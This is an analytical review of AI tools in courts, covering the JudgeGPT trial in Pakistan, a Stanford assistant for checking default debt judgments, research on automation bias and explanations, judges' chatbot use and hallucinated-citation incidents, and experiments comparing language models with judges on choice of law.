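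A total effect can be small even when the effects on individuals are large. In Virginia, longer sentences for some people cancelled out shorter ones for others. The review also leaves out Albright's study of Kentucky, where a recommendation seems to have changed decisions even without new information about risk.

The claim about over-reliance is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite frequent overrides and the score's fading influence in Virginia, but a judge can reject half of all recommendations and still accept the other half without checking them. In the mid-Atlantic city, skilled and unskilled judges overrode the tool about equally often. At least in the early years, Virginia's judges gave longer sentences to people who missed a policy-based cut-off by a point. They may have been deferring to the state's policy rather than trusting the score too much, but they still gave the cut-off more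 weight than the difference in risk justified.

A better test would check whether judges accept wrong advice as readily as right advice. Skitka did this in a simulated cockpit by making the aid wrong on purpose. Researchers couldn't do the same in real sentencing, but they could give judges written versions of old cases, add errors to some of the risk scores and see which errors the judges catch.

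## A randomised trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan's trial courts

JudgeGPT is a chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges. Unlike the risk scores in American courts, it produces text. A judge can ask it to explain a law, correct the grammar of a ruling or suggest who should win a case. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built the tool with Pakistan's judiciary and tested it on about half of the country's trial judges (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026).

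Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In 2024 its courts had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in trial courts. Before the randomised trial, only about 25% of the judges were familiar with language models such as ChatGPT.

### Looking up the law before answering

A language model that answers a legal question without source documents may describe a ruling that does not exist. Nukta's *Use of AI in courts* reports that Pakistan's Supreme Court cited a study in which GPT-4 had a 58% hallucination rate on legal questions. JudgeGPT also uses models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but adds retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a library for relevant documents, then gives them to the model along with the question.

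The library holds 943 statutes and 128,292 judicial opinions from 1900 to 2024, split into overlapping passages of several hundred words. One participant asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. To answer such a question, the software picks search terms and ranks the passages with BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives rare words more weight than common ones. It adds the ten highest-ranked passages to the question, along with hidden instructions to cite only the cases supplied. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the source.

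A judge can open a footnote to check whether JudgeGPT's answer misstates a ruling. But a keyword search can miss a ruling that makes the same point in different words, and the footnotes won't show that it is missing. The model can also still draw on what it learned in training. In Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Ash argues that fixing hallucinations takes a search tool and not just a smarter model, but the researchers do not report how often JudgeGPT still gets the law wrong.

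### Access with and without training

The trial had three groups so that the researchers could separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of learning to use it.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | March 2024 (487), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
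| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and the lecturers repeatedly told them to check its answers against the sources. The general course covered legal research tools, machine learning and AI bias. The control group took the general course, so all three groups took a course.

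The groups are harder to compare than they appear in the table, because there were two lotteries. The first split 979 judges between spring and autumn training, according to *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the design registered that October. Another 580 judges signed up later, and a second lottery divided them among the three groups. All the judges in the general-training and control groups were therefore late registrants, while 82% of those with targeted training had registered early. Late registrants used online legal resources less and were less confident in their legal research.

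Mehmood and colleagues adjust for differences like these and compare each wave of trained judges separately. In the full sample, targeted training raised the share of judges who said they used generative AI at least once a week by 13 percentage points. Among late registrants, where the lottery makes the comparison fair, the increase was 7.7 points with targeted training and 6.8 with general training. Either increase could be due to chance in a sample of about 350.

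### What judges asked for

The platform's records show a much larger difference. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those with general training. Some of those prompts were for assignments in the targeted course, but the gap kept widening over the months that followed.

The researchers used a language model to sort the judges' prompts by task. On average, 40% of a judge's conversations were general legal questions, 17% were requests to improve existing text, and 15% were requests to write something new. Targeted training shifted use towards improving and summarising text and away from general legal questions, in line with the advice given in the course.

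Judges can check JudgeGPT's language edits much more easily than its answers to legal questions. A judge who asks for grammar corrections can compare them with the original, but one who asks about a filing deadline has to look up the law to check the answer, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. By moving judges towards tasks they can check, training could raise the share of JudgeGPT's mistakes that they catch, even if the tool makes just as many.

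In about a fifth of prompts, judges handed over a central part of their job, such as choosing the outcome or supplying the reasoning. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Judges with targeted training more often made the decision themselves and asked JudgeGPT to write it up. But they also used the tool far more, so the number of decisions they handed over could still rise. For example, if training cut the share of prompts that hand over a decision from 25% to 15%, a judge who went from 50 prompts to 200 would hand over 30 decisions instead of about 12.

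The model that sorted the conversations received only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies, so the results cannot show how often the replies were wrong or how often judges accepted wrong ones. The platform stored both sides of each conversation, so the records needed to measure this exist. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Ash and Mehmood, 2024), the trial's first registration, proposed matching the chatbot's text to the judges' rulings. This comparison would show whether the lectures on checking sources worked.

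### More cases resolved

Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared 118 districts from 2021 to 2024, asking whether output rose more in 2024 where a larger share of judges had taken the targeted course that March. They estimate that

extra cases per year = 9,239 × share of judges trained

In the district with median exposure, the share was about 20%, which gives 1,848 extra cases. That is 6.3% of the 29,201 cases that the average district resolves in a year. A few very large districts raise that average, and the same number of extra cases would be about 16% in a district with the median caseload of 11,731.

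This estimate does not use the control group, whose course began after the court data ended. It also cannot show whether access to the assistant without training would have raised output. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training, but the trial tested the effect of training only on use of the assistant, attitudes and writing.

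The share of trained judges in a district was also only partly random, because it depended on how many judges volunteered. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each, with eight volunteers in one and two in the other. If the lottery picks half the volunteers in each district for the spring course, the trained shares are 20% and 5%. The district with more volunteers may have been about to speed up anyway. The researchers control for the number of judges and vacancies but not for the number of volunteers.

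The estimate also implies a large effect per judge. Dividing 9,239 by the 20 judges in an average district gives 462 extra cases a year for each trained judge, or 38.5 a month on top of the usual 115. Yet those judges sent only around 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have to account for about two extra cases. It seems unlikely that JudgeGPT produced the whole increase, even though judges might reuse a good template many times.

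Something besides JudgeGPT was certainly changing in 2024, when courts nationwide resolved 50% more cases than the year before, and 82% more criminal cases. If that increase happened to be larger in districts with more volunteers, it would look like an effect of JudgeGPT.

Mehmood and colleagues reply with several checks. Before the trial, districts with more trained judges did not differ significantly from the others in caseloads, vacancies or the number of judges, and their output had not been growing noticeably faster. The estimate stayed positive when they left out any one region. They also simulated 1,000 random assignments of the training, and the real estimate was far larger than most of the simulated ones. Judges did not report working longer hours, so they were probably not just working harder.

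The paper's summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a labelling mistake, but if such values entered the main calculation, a few extreme districts could have driven the result.

The economist David Autor, who was not involved in the study, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the 6.3% increase was credible. Some increase is plausible, but its size is much less certain than the published margin of error suggests.

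### Fewer appeals, similar writing

If faster decisions had led to more errors, appeals might have risen. At median exposure, they fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. This drop is less than 1% and could be due to chance.

Timing alone could produce a fall that small. At the average rate, 1,848 extra cases would lead to about 36 appeals. If five or six came after the year ended, the recorded rate would fall by about 0.17 even though litigants were appealing just as often. Appeals are also a weak sign of correctness, because a losing party may lack the money to appeal or may not notice the error. Reversals by the High Courts would be better evidence, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for enough of them.

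The researchers also looked at the judges' rulings. They had planned to use a random sample from the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, but instead used rulings that judges submitted during the courses. Judges could therefore have sent in their better work. The main analysis of writing covers at most 259 of the 1,559 judges.

The length and readability of the rulings hardly changed. Rulings in the treatment group had about three fewer references to statutes and precedents than the control group's average of seven, with a margin of error of about six either way. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out a large decline in legal support for the rulings.

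The study used GPT-5-mini, a language model, to compare the overall quality of rulings each judge wrote before and after the course. The model rated the later ruling better in 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Both figures should have been near 50% if nothing had changed, so nearly half of the gap comes from an unexplained decline in the control group. The gap also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

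Two Pakistani lawyers checked the model's choices on 90 pairs of rulings, without knowing which ruling came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would have produced 50% agreement. If the lawyers were equally likely to disagree with the model whether it chose the earlier or the later ruling, they would have preferred the later ruling about 54% of the time for trained judges and 47% for the control group, shrinking the gap from 17 points to seven.

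Neither the lawyers nor the model had the evidence from the cases, so they could judge how well a ruling was written and argued but not whether the right party won. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology, similarly said in Telkom University's article that it was unclear whether the quality of justice had improved.

### Judges who did not answer

The follow-up survey results cover about 1,070 of the 1,559 judges. If judges who disliked JudgeGPT were less likely to answer, the results would overstate how popular and widely used it was.

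Mehmood and colleagues tested this with a worst-case calculation. If 80% of trained judges answered but only 70% of the control group did, for example, the researchers would drop the most favourable eighth of the trained judges' answers to equalise the response rates, then recalculate the effect. With the real data, the effect of targeted training on frequent AI use remained positive, between 2 and 32 percentage points. Effects on support for AI and on the course's perceived usefulness also remained positive.

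Another of their checks is less convincing. They report that the judges who answered had similar backgrounds in all three groups, but the table includes only 16 control judges and five with general training, so only the biggest differences would show. Dropout is a problem for the rulings, which the worst-case test does not cover, but not for the court statistics, which cover every district in the study.

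### A return of $38.50 per dollar

The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts a net $38.50. In their calculation, ten judges resolve 1,150 cases a month without the tool. If each judge resolves 153.5 cases a month with JudgeGPT, eight judges can do the same work. Employing two fewer judges saves $24,646 a year, and running JudgeGPT for the other eight costs $624, so the net saving is $24,022.

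Pakistan did not employ fewer judges, which is unsurprising given the backlog. Mehmood and colleagues say the figure represents the value of extra capacity rather than money saved. It excludes the cost of building and supporting the tool, and of the training they consider essential. When they roughly triple the running cost to allow for some overheads, the return falls to $11.80.

The calculation also relies on the doubtful 38.5 extra cases a month, but JudgeGPT would be cheap even if that number were far too high. A judge's salary is about $9 per resolved case and the tool costs $6.50 a month for each active user, so one extra case a month per user would cover its running costs.

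Use of JudgeGPT has fallen. In March 2025, 692 people logged in at least once. In May 2026, 234 of the 1,531 people with accounts did. The Decoder argues that the trial's gains are probably a minimum, because GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Ash says the team has since updated both the model and the library, but better answers won't help judges who have stopped logging in. Some may have switched to commercial chatbots. In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group, who had no JudgeGPT accounts, said they used AI in their judicial work at least once a week.

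## AI review of debt cases in California

A Stanford University team measured how often law students, standing in for court staff, accepted wrong answers from a tool that checks debt cases. The records from Pakistan do not show how often judges did so with JudgeGPT. The debt-case tool shows quotations from the case file beside its advice, so the study also provides evidence on whether explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes.

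### When nobody answers the lawsuit

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. Debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them, bring many of these cases. According to the research group Debt Collection Lab, debtors may never have received proper notice of the suit or may not know how to answer it. After a default judgment, the debt buyer can take money from the debtor's wages or bank accounts.

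*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a defendant doesn't respond, only the court checks the claim. Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California* explains that state law requires debt buyers to support their claims with business records and a sworn declaration before they can win by default. But the Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and its research attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements. The files average 55 pages.

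Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. The court should have refused 4% of them, for example because the debt was too old to sue over. It should have granted a smaller judgment in another 10% and required corrected paperwork first in 32%. If 4% of 30,000 judgments a year should have been refused, that would be 1,200. These rates are rough. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, covered 100 cases and found that four should have been refused, four reduced and 37 corrected.

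### How the assistant checks a file

The Stanford tool, called the Default Assistant, breaks the legal requirements into small questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the debtor's last payment. It handles each question in four steps:

1. Software converts the file to text and finds the four or ten pages closest in meaning to the question.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the question.
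3. Text-matching software looks for each of these in the file, discards any it can't find and replaces the rest with the file's exact wording.
4. The model uses the remaining quotations to write a short explanation and a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

The reviewer sees the recommendation, explanation and quotations together, and can open the original page with the quoted passage highlighted. If a case fails any of the small questions within a requirement, it fails the whole requirement.

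The third step keeps invented quotations off the screen, but the model can still misread a real one. A quotation also can't prove that something is missing from the file. If the assistant finds no evidence of the debtor's address and recommends "not satisfied", the reviewer must search the file or trust that the software picked the right pages. The software rarely picked the wrong pages in the 20 cases the researchers used to develop the tool.

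### Twelve cases each

The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes in a course designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They then split the students at random between two rooms. Everyone had the same checklist, the same files and up to 10 minutes for each of 12 cases, but only one room had the AI assistant. Research assistants, also law students, had created the answer key, spending about 14 minutes on each case. Three of them marked each case, and the majority view counted as correct.

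The analysis uses 204 reviews from each room. Together, these are about half of the 792 reviews that 66 students would produce at 12 each, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (5.6% in the earlier version) and 25.9% faster. Accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and the time for a whole case fell from just under six minutes to just over four.

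| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the four-year limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
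| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount no higher than in the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Accuracy improved most for the payment date, the balance and the address, which reviewers must search for across many pages. Errors about the balance fell by 62%. The assistant saved less time on proof of agreement, which is usually in one place, and on the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning. Those two savings could be due to chance.

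### What the accuracy figures hide

Most cases met most requirements, so a reviewer who approved everything would also have scored about 94%. The published rates allow a rough estimate of how many errors of each kind the students made across 1,428 decisions, 89 of which involved a real defect.

| | Defects missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 89 | 0 | 89 |
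| Students alone | 22 | 145 | 167 |
| Students with assistant | 14 | 77 | 91 |

The court came close to approving everything. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court refused none on these grounds. A missed defect harms the debtor, while a false alarm delays the debt buyer and takes up some of the court's time. If missing a defect is the worse error, the students' reviews are better than blanket approval, even though the total number of errors is nearly the same.

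The assistant's main effect was to halve the false alarms. It also helped students catch more defects, mostly requests for too much money. Students caught 17 of 18 of these with the assistant and 11 of 18 without it, but also raised about five more false alarms. Of the 11 defects that should have led the court to refuse the judgment, students caught nine with the assistant and eight without it.

Even the students without AI were much better than the court at spotting serious defects. They had more time than court staff, and they had an explicit checklist, which the court's procedure lacks. A checklist might bring some of the benefit without AI, but the experiment did not test this because both groups had one.

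### When the advice was wrong

The assistant alone would have made about 104 errors, compared with 91 for students using it. Students using the assistant did better than both students working alone and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. That would be complementarity, but the advantage over the assistant alone was not statistically significant. Judging by the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the result is still better than usual for a choice between fixed options.

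Worledge and colleagues also found that students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but unaided students tended to get slightly more of the same items right. So there was some automation bias, though it affected few cases, and the gains from good advice outweighed it.

The assistant was right about 93% of the time, so to match its accuracy, students had to reject its wrong recommendations at nearly 13 times the rate at which they rejected its correct ones. If they caught 60 of its 104 errors, they must have wrongly rejected 47 of its 1,324 correct recommendations, or 3.6%, to finish with 91 errors. The ratio between the two rejection rates would then be about 16, slightly more than they needed to match the assistant.

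### Explanations that persuade

Ordinary explanations of an AI's advice have often failed to help people catch its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged beer and book reviews or answered law school admission questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve. On beer reviews, people were 88% accurate with an explanation of the AI's answer and 89% accurate without one.

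In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 adults hard factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, some of which were wrong. The table shows how often people agreed with the chatbot.

| The chatbot's answer came with | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
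| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. Even with sources alone, people still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers, perhaps partly because 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. The Default Assistant shows the quotation on the screen, so a first check takes almost no effort, but it also adds an explanation. The Stanford experiment had no group that received the advice without quotations, so it can't show that the quotations were what helped.

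### Eight judges and a "what if"

An explanation can also fail because the user has no use for it. Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight state judges for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* The judges already worked with the Public Safety Assessment, the bail risk score from the Wisconsin trial. They decided fictional bail cases while thinking aloud. After each decision, they saw how a single change to the defendant's record would have changed the tool's recommendation. For example, one fewer missed court date might have led to lighter conditions. This was meant to show judges how sensitive the tool was, so they could decide how far to trust it.

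At first the judges thought the defendant's record had changed. One saw a hypothetical with one missed court date instead of two and took it as the new record. In a real court, this mistake could put someone in jail over a conviction that never happened. Once the judges understood that the changes were imaginary, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, and nearly all of them could then explain what the hypotheticals meant, but they still ignored them. Only one judge described using the hypotheticals roughly as intended, saying that a large jump after a small change would raise doubts about the tool's "underlying math".

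Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is part of the reason the hypotheticals didn't work. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not how a formula would have scored the same defendant with a different past. The study included only eight judges, and a better display might have worked. Still, the judges couldn't look up the hypotheticals in the case, whereas a reviewer can look up a quoted payment date and use it to answer a question they already have to decide.

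### Highlighting beats a summary

One experiment complicates the conclusion that evidence helps and accounts of the machine's reasoning do not. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students each read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. Some had a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some had AI highlighting in the text, some had both and some had neither. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the model's summary, so it was an account of the machine's reasoning.

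Students without AI took 22 minutes on average, while those with highlighting alone took just under 16, about 30% less. Summaries alone made no difference to the time. Students with both tools were slower than those with highlighting alone, although the difference was only marginally significant. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

Highlighting may have worked better than a summary because it keeps readers in the original document, while a summary adds more to read and perhaps to check. The students did no better on questions whose answers the software had highlighted, so the benefit did not come simply from pointing them to the right lines. Nielsen and colleagues could not establish the mechanism. They also used only complaints that the AI had summarised well, so their results can't show whether highlighting helps readers notice a mistake.

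### Before a court uses it

Law students learning a task in one afternoon may not behave like staff who have reviewed hundreds of files. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which students and judges decided cases differently, but think the difference may be smaller when the task is finding facts. Experienced staff might catch more of the assistant's mistakes, or they might grow used to it and stop checking for them.

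Time is a bigger concern. Even with the assistant, students took slightly longer per case than court staff now spend, so a court that adopted it might get more thorough reviews but not faster ones. If the court kept its current pace of four minutes per case, staff might accept the assistant's advice without opening the file. The students' record of catching mistakes would then be weak evidence of how well staff would catch them.

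The results also cover only one type of case, with requirements that are mostly matters of fact. Every reviewed case included a sworn declaration and proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone would notice if either were missing. The researchers tested the assistant alone for bias by giving 155 case files different names that suggested the defendant's race and gender. Its average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

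Karin Schwartz, a California judge, argues in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026) that default review suits AI, provided the court can follow links to the record, because much of it is structured checks. Schwartz also warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. For example, if the assistant misreads one debt buyer's standard form, it could give the same wrong advice in every case that uses the form. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the Los Angeles court, which could show whether staff still notice such errors after months of mostly good advice.

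## Judges' own use of chatbots and the rules that limit it

Researchers built JudgeGPT and the Default Assistant for courts and measured how people used them. Many judges and clerks have started using commercial AI products without such testing, and courts have had to write rules afterwards. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that several of the court's judges were already using AI on their own in 2024, with no oversight.

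### A survey of federal judges

In December 2025, Northwestern University researchers working with the New York City Bar Association surveyed a random sample of 502 of 1,738 US federal judges, and 112 replied. The legal news site LawNext reports that 61.6% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% had used, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%.

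| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8% who draft filed documents with AI amount to two judges. With so few, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to about 6%, which would be more than 100 federal judges.

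The survey's stated margin of error, plus or minus nine percentage points, accounts for chance in which judges the researchers picked but not for the 390 who never answered. If none of those 390 used AI, 14% of the sample would be users, and if all of them did, 91% would be. Both extremes are unlikely, but judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more inclined to reply.

The judges' answers also conflict. When asked about a list of specific tools, 38.4% said they never used any of them, but in response to a separate question, 50.9% said they do not use AI in their work. So about one judge in eight seems to have used an AI tool and then reported not using AI. Some may not count the AI inside Westlaw. Others may have been reluctant to admit using AI, since less than two months earlier two federal judges had acknowledged that it was behind faulty orders.

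Staff use of AI is even harder to measure, because the survey asked judges about it rather than the staff themselves. About 40% of judges said that others in their chambers use AI for legal research, and several weren't sure how their staff use it. One judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written herself. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo were fake.

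The survey is decent evidence that AI has reached many federal chambers and that judges use it mostly for research, but it is poor evidence that AI-drafted rulings are rare. Both judges who issued the faulty orders said someone else had used the AI, so neither would have had to count himself among the 1.8%.

### Two orders that skipped review

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the pharmaceutical company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists them. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they had not made, included quotations that did not appear in the cited rulings, and gave the opposite of the actual outcome for some cases. Neals withdrew the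 opinion the day after the lawyers wrote.

In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Both the law school and Neals's chambers prohibited this, though Neals had given his own rule only orally. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but someone entered this early draft on the court's docket before any review. Neals does not say who entered it or explain how legal research produced invented statements by the defendants.

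The other order, issued on July 20, 2025 by Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law banning diversity programmes in public schools. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law and cited a case that does not exist. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file for a first draft. Again, someone posted an early draft that had skipped the usual review. The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

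According to these accounts, nobody reviewed the drafts that contained the errors, so the cases provide little evidence about how well judges catch AI mistakes when they look for them. The cases do suggest that a chatbot's first draft may be easier to mistake for the final version, because it can look finished, while a person's early draft usually has gaps and notes.

A statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee instead describes the orders as ones "that the judges approved". A judge neglected his own check if he approved a draft without reading it closely, but if he never saw the draft, the filing system failed by letting it through.

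In both cases, the opposing side caught the error. This check depends on the opponent having a lawyer and a reason to read closely. In the Los Angeles debt cases, where only 6% of defendants respond, an invented precedent could easily go unnoticed.

Neals put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. Wingate's approach seems better because it doesn't rely only on staff obeying a ban, and the New Jersey intern had already broken two. Staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, whether a person or a chatbot invented it. But a printout won't reveal that a draft misreports a real case's outcome unless the second clerk reads it.

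Neals's ban also dismayed supporters of the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quotes judges and law professors who think courts would gain more by embracing AI. Judges in the Northwestern survey were similarly divided. A third allowed their staff to use AI, 38% prohibited or discouraged it, and a quarter had no official policy. Nearly half said the courts had offered them no training. In Pakistan, training changed what judges used AI for.

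### Invented cases in Quebec

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited case law that did not exist, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that the defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada rulings.

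Nobody has confirmed whether the judge or anyone else used AI, who drafted the disputed passages, or who checked them. If the defendants are right, nobody looked up the cases before the judgment came out. As in the American orders, the losing side raised the complaint.

A second Quebec case, which is better documented, concerned an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties to a dispute agree to use instead of a court. The arbitrator had rejected a claim against a Montreal health authority because the claimants missed a deadline. On April 22, 2026, the Superior Court annulled the decision because its reasoning rested on sources that AI had made up. The court said the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). The lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) explains that the ruling rests on a party's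 right to be heard by the person who decides the case. The arbitrator breached that right if a language model in effect decided the case and wrote the reasons, but not if he merely used the model as a tool.

The fake citations, which were the evidence for delegation, show that the arbitrator did not check the sources, but they don't show that he let the chatbot choose the winner. He could have decided first and then asked it for supporting authorities. Some of Pakistan's judges also decided first and then used JudgeGPT. The court's approach still makes sense, since the parties could see only the written reasons, and reasons based on invented rulings can't show that anyone weighed the case. But delegation will become harder to detect as models invent fewer citations, because an arbitrator who delegates everything to a model that cites real cases would leave no such evidence.

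### No damages for the losing side

People generally can't sue a judge they suspect of leaving a decision to AI. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had handed over the whole decision in his case to AI. He argued that such a ruling was not the act of a judge, so the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits should not apply. Federal judge Gloria Navarro ruled that immunity applies even if the allegation is true, because deciding a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job (*Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, Tom's Hardware, August 2026). Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI, or whether the law would allow it.

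This is consistent with the Quebec arbitration ruling, because one case was about whether a decision stands and the other about whether the decision-maker pays. A party can still appeal a faulty judgment, but appeals cost money, and the party first has to find the fault. Discipline is also unlikely. Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* quotes Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, as saying that nobody could compel the judges behind the two American orders to explain what had happened. The judges gave explanations only after a senator asked for them.

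The remaining incentive is reputation, which may be a strong one. One judge in the Northwestern survey said that after publishing invented citations, "I'd have to give serious consideration to resigning." Albright's account of bail in Kentucky also relies on judges' fear of visible mistakes. An invented citation is among the most visible mistakes a judge can make, but a judge who adopts a chatbot's slanted summary of the evidence runs much less risk of embarrassment.

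### A model that always followed the law

The best evidence for giving AI more of a judge's work comes from Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They gave the language model GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a driver has injured his passenger, whose pain and suffering is worth $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

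Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treated as the state where both people live.

| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
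|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law (cap) | Nebraska law (no cap) |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law (no cap) | Kansas law (cap) |

The researchers also varied which of the two people was more likeable, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. Judges had 50 minutes and received findings of fact, a brief from each side and the full text of every source the briefs cited.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, though with 61 judges the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 65%. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more likeable person. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did worse than the judges, and the difference was slight.

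This gives supporters of machine judging a strong argument. The passenger's award changes by $500,000 depending on a point of law that judges seem to decide almost at random. A model decides it correctly, in moments and for very little money, which matters in a country like Pakistan with millions of pending cases. Having a judge review the answer would not help, because any override of advice that is always right would be a mistake.

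That last step works only if departing from the law is always a mistake, and Posner and Saran themselves question this. Where the law is a standard, a judge who seems to depart from it may be using the discretion it allows. Legal realism, a long tradition in legal thought, also holds that judges bend rules for moral or practical reasons and that this helps the law develop and keep public support. On that view, a machine that never bends a rule could be dangerous.

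The discretion defence works for South Dakota but hardly for Wyoming, where the rule leaves judges nothing to weigh. The results also don't fit well with the appeal to justice. If the judges had set the law aside to be fair, they would probably have favoured the paramedic over the drug dealer, and they did not. Their ideas of fairness may have cancelled out, with some disliking damage caps and others disliking large awards. Or they may have been confused, because they had less than an hour to decide a case in an unfamiliar area of law.

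An earlier experiment gives the realist defence more support. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the older model GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had also decided. The judges were more lenient when the defendant regretted the violence than when he mocked the tribunal, although his attitude had no bearing on the legal question. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran leave open whether this made it a better or worse judge. Remorse could reasonably count in sentencing, but it is harder to see why it should change the legal definition of aiding a crime.

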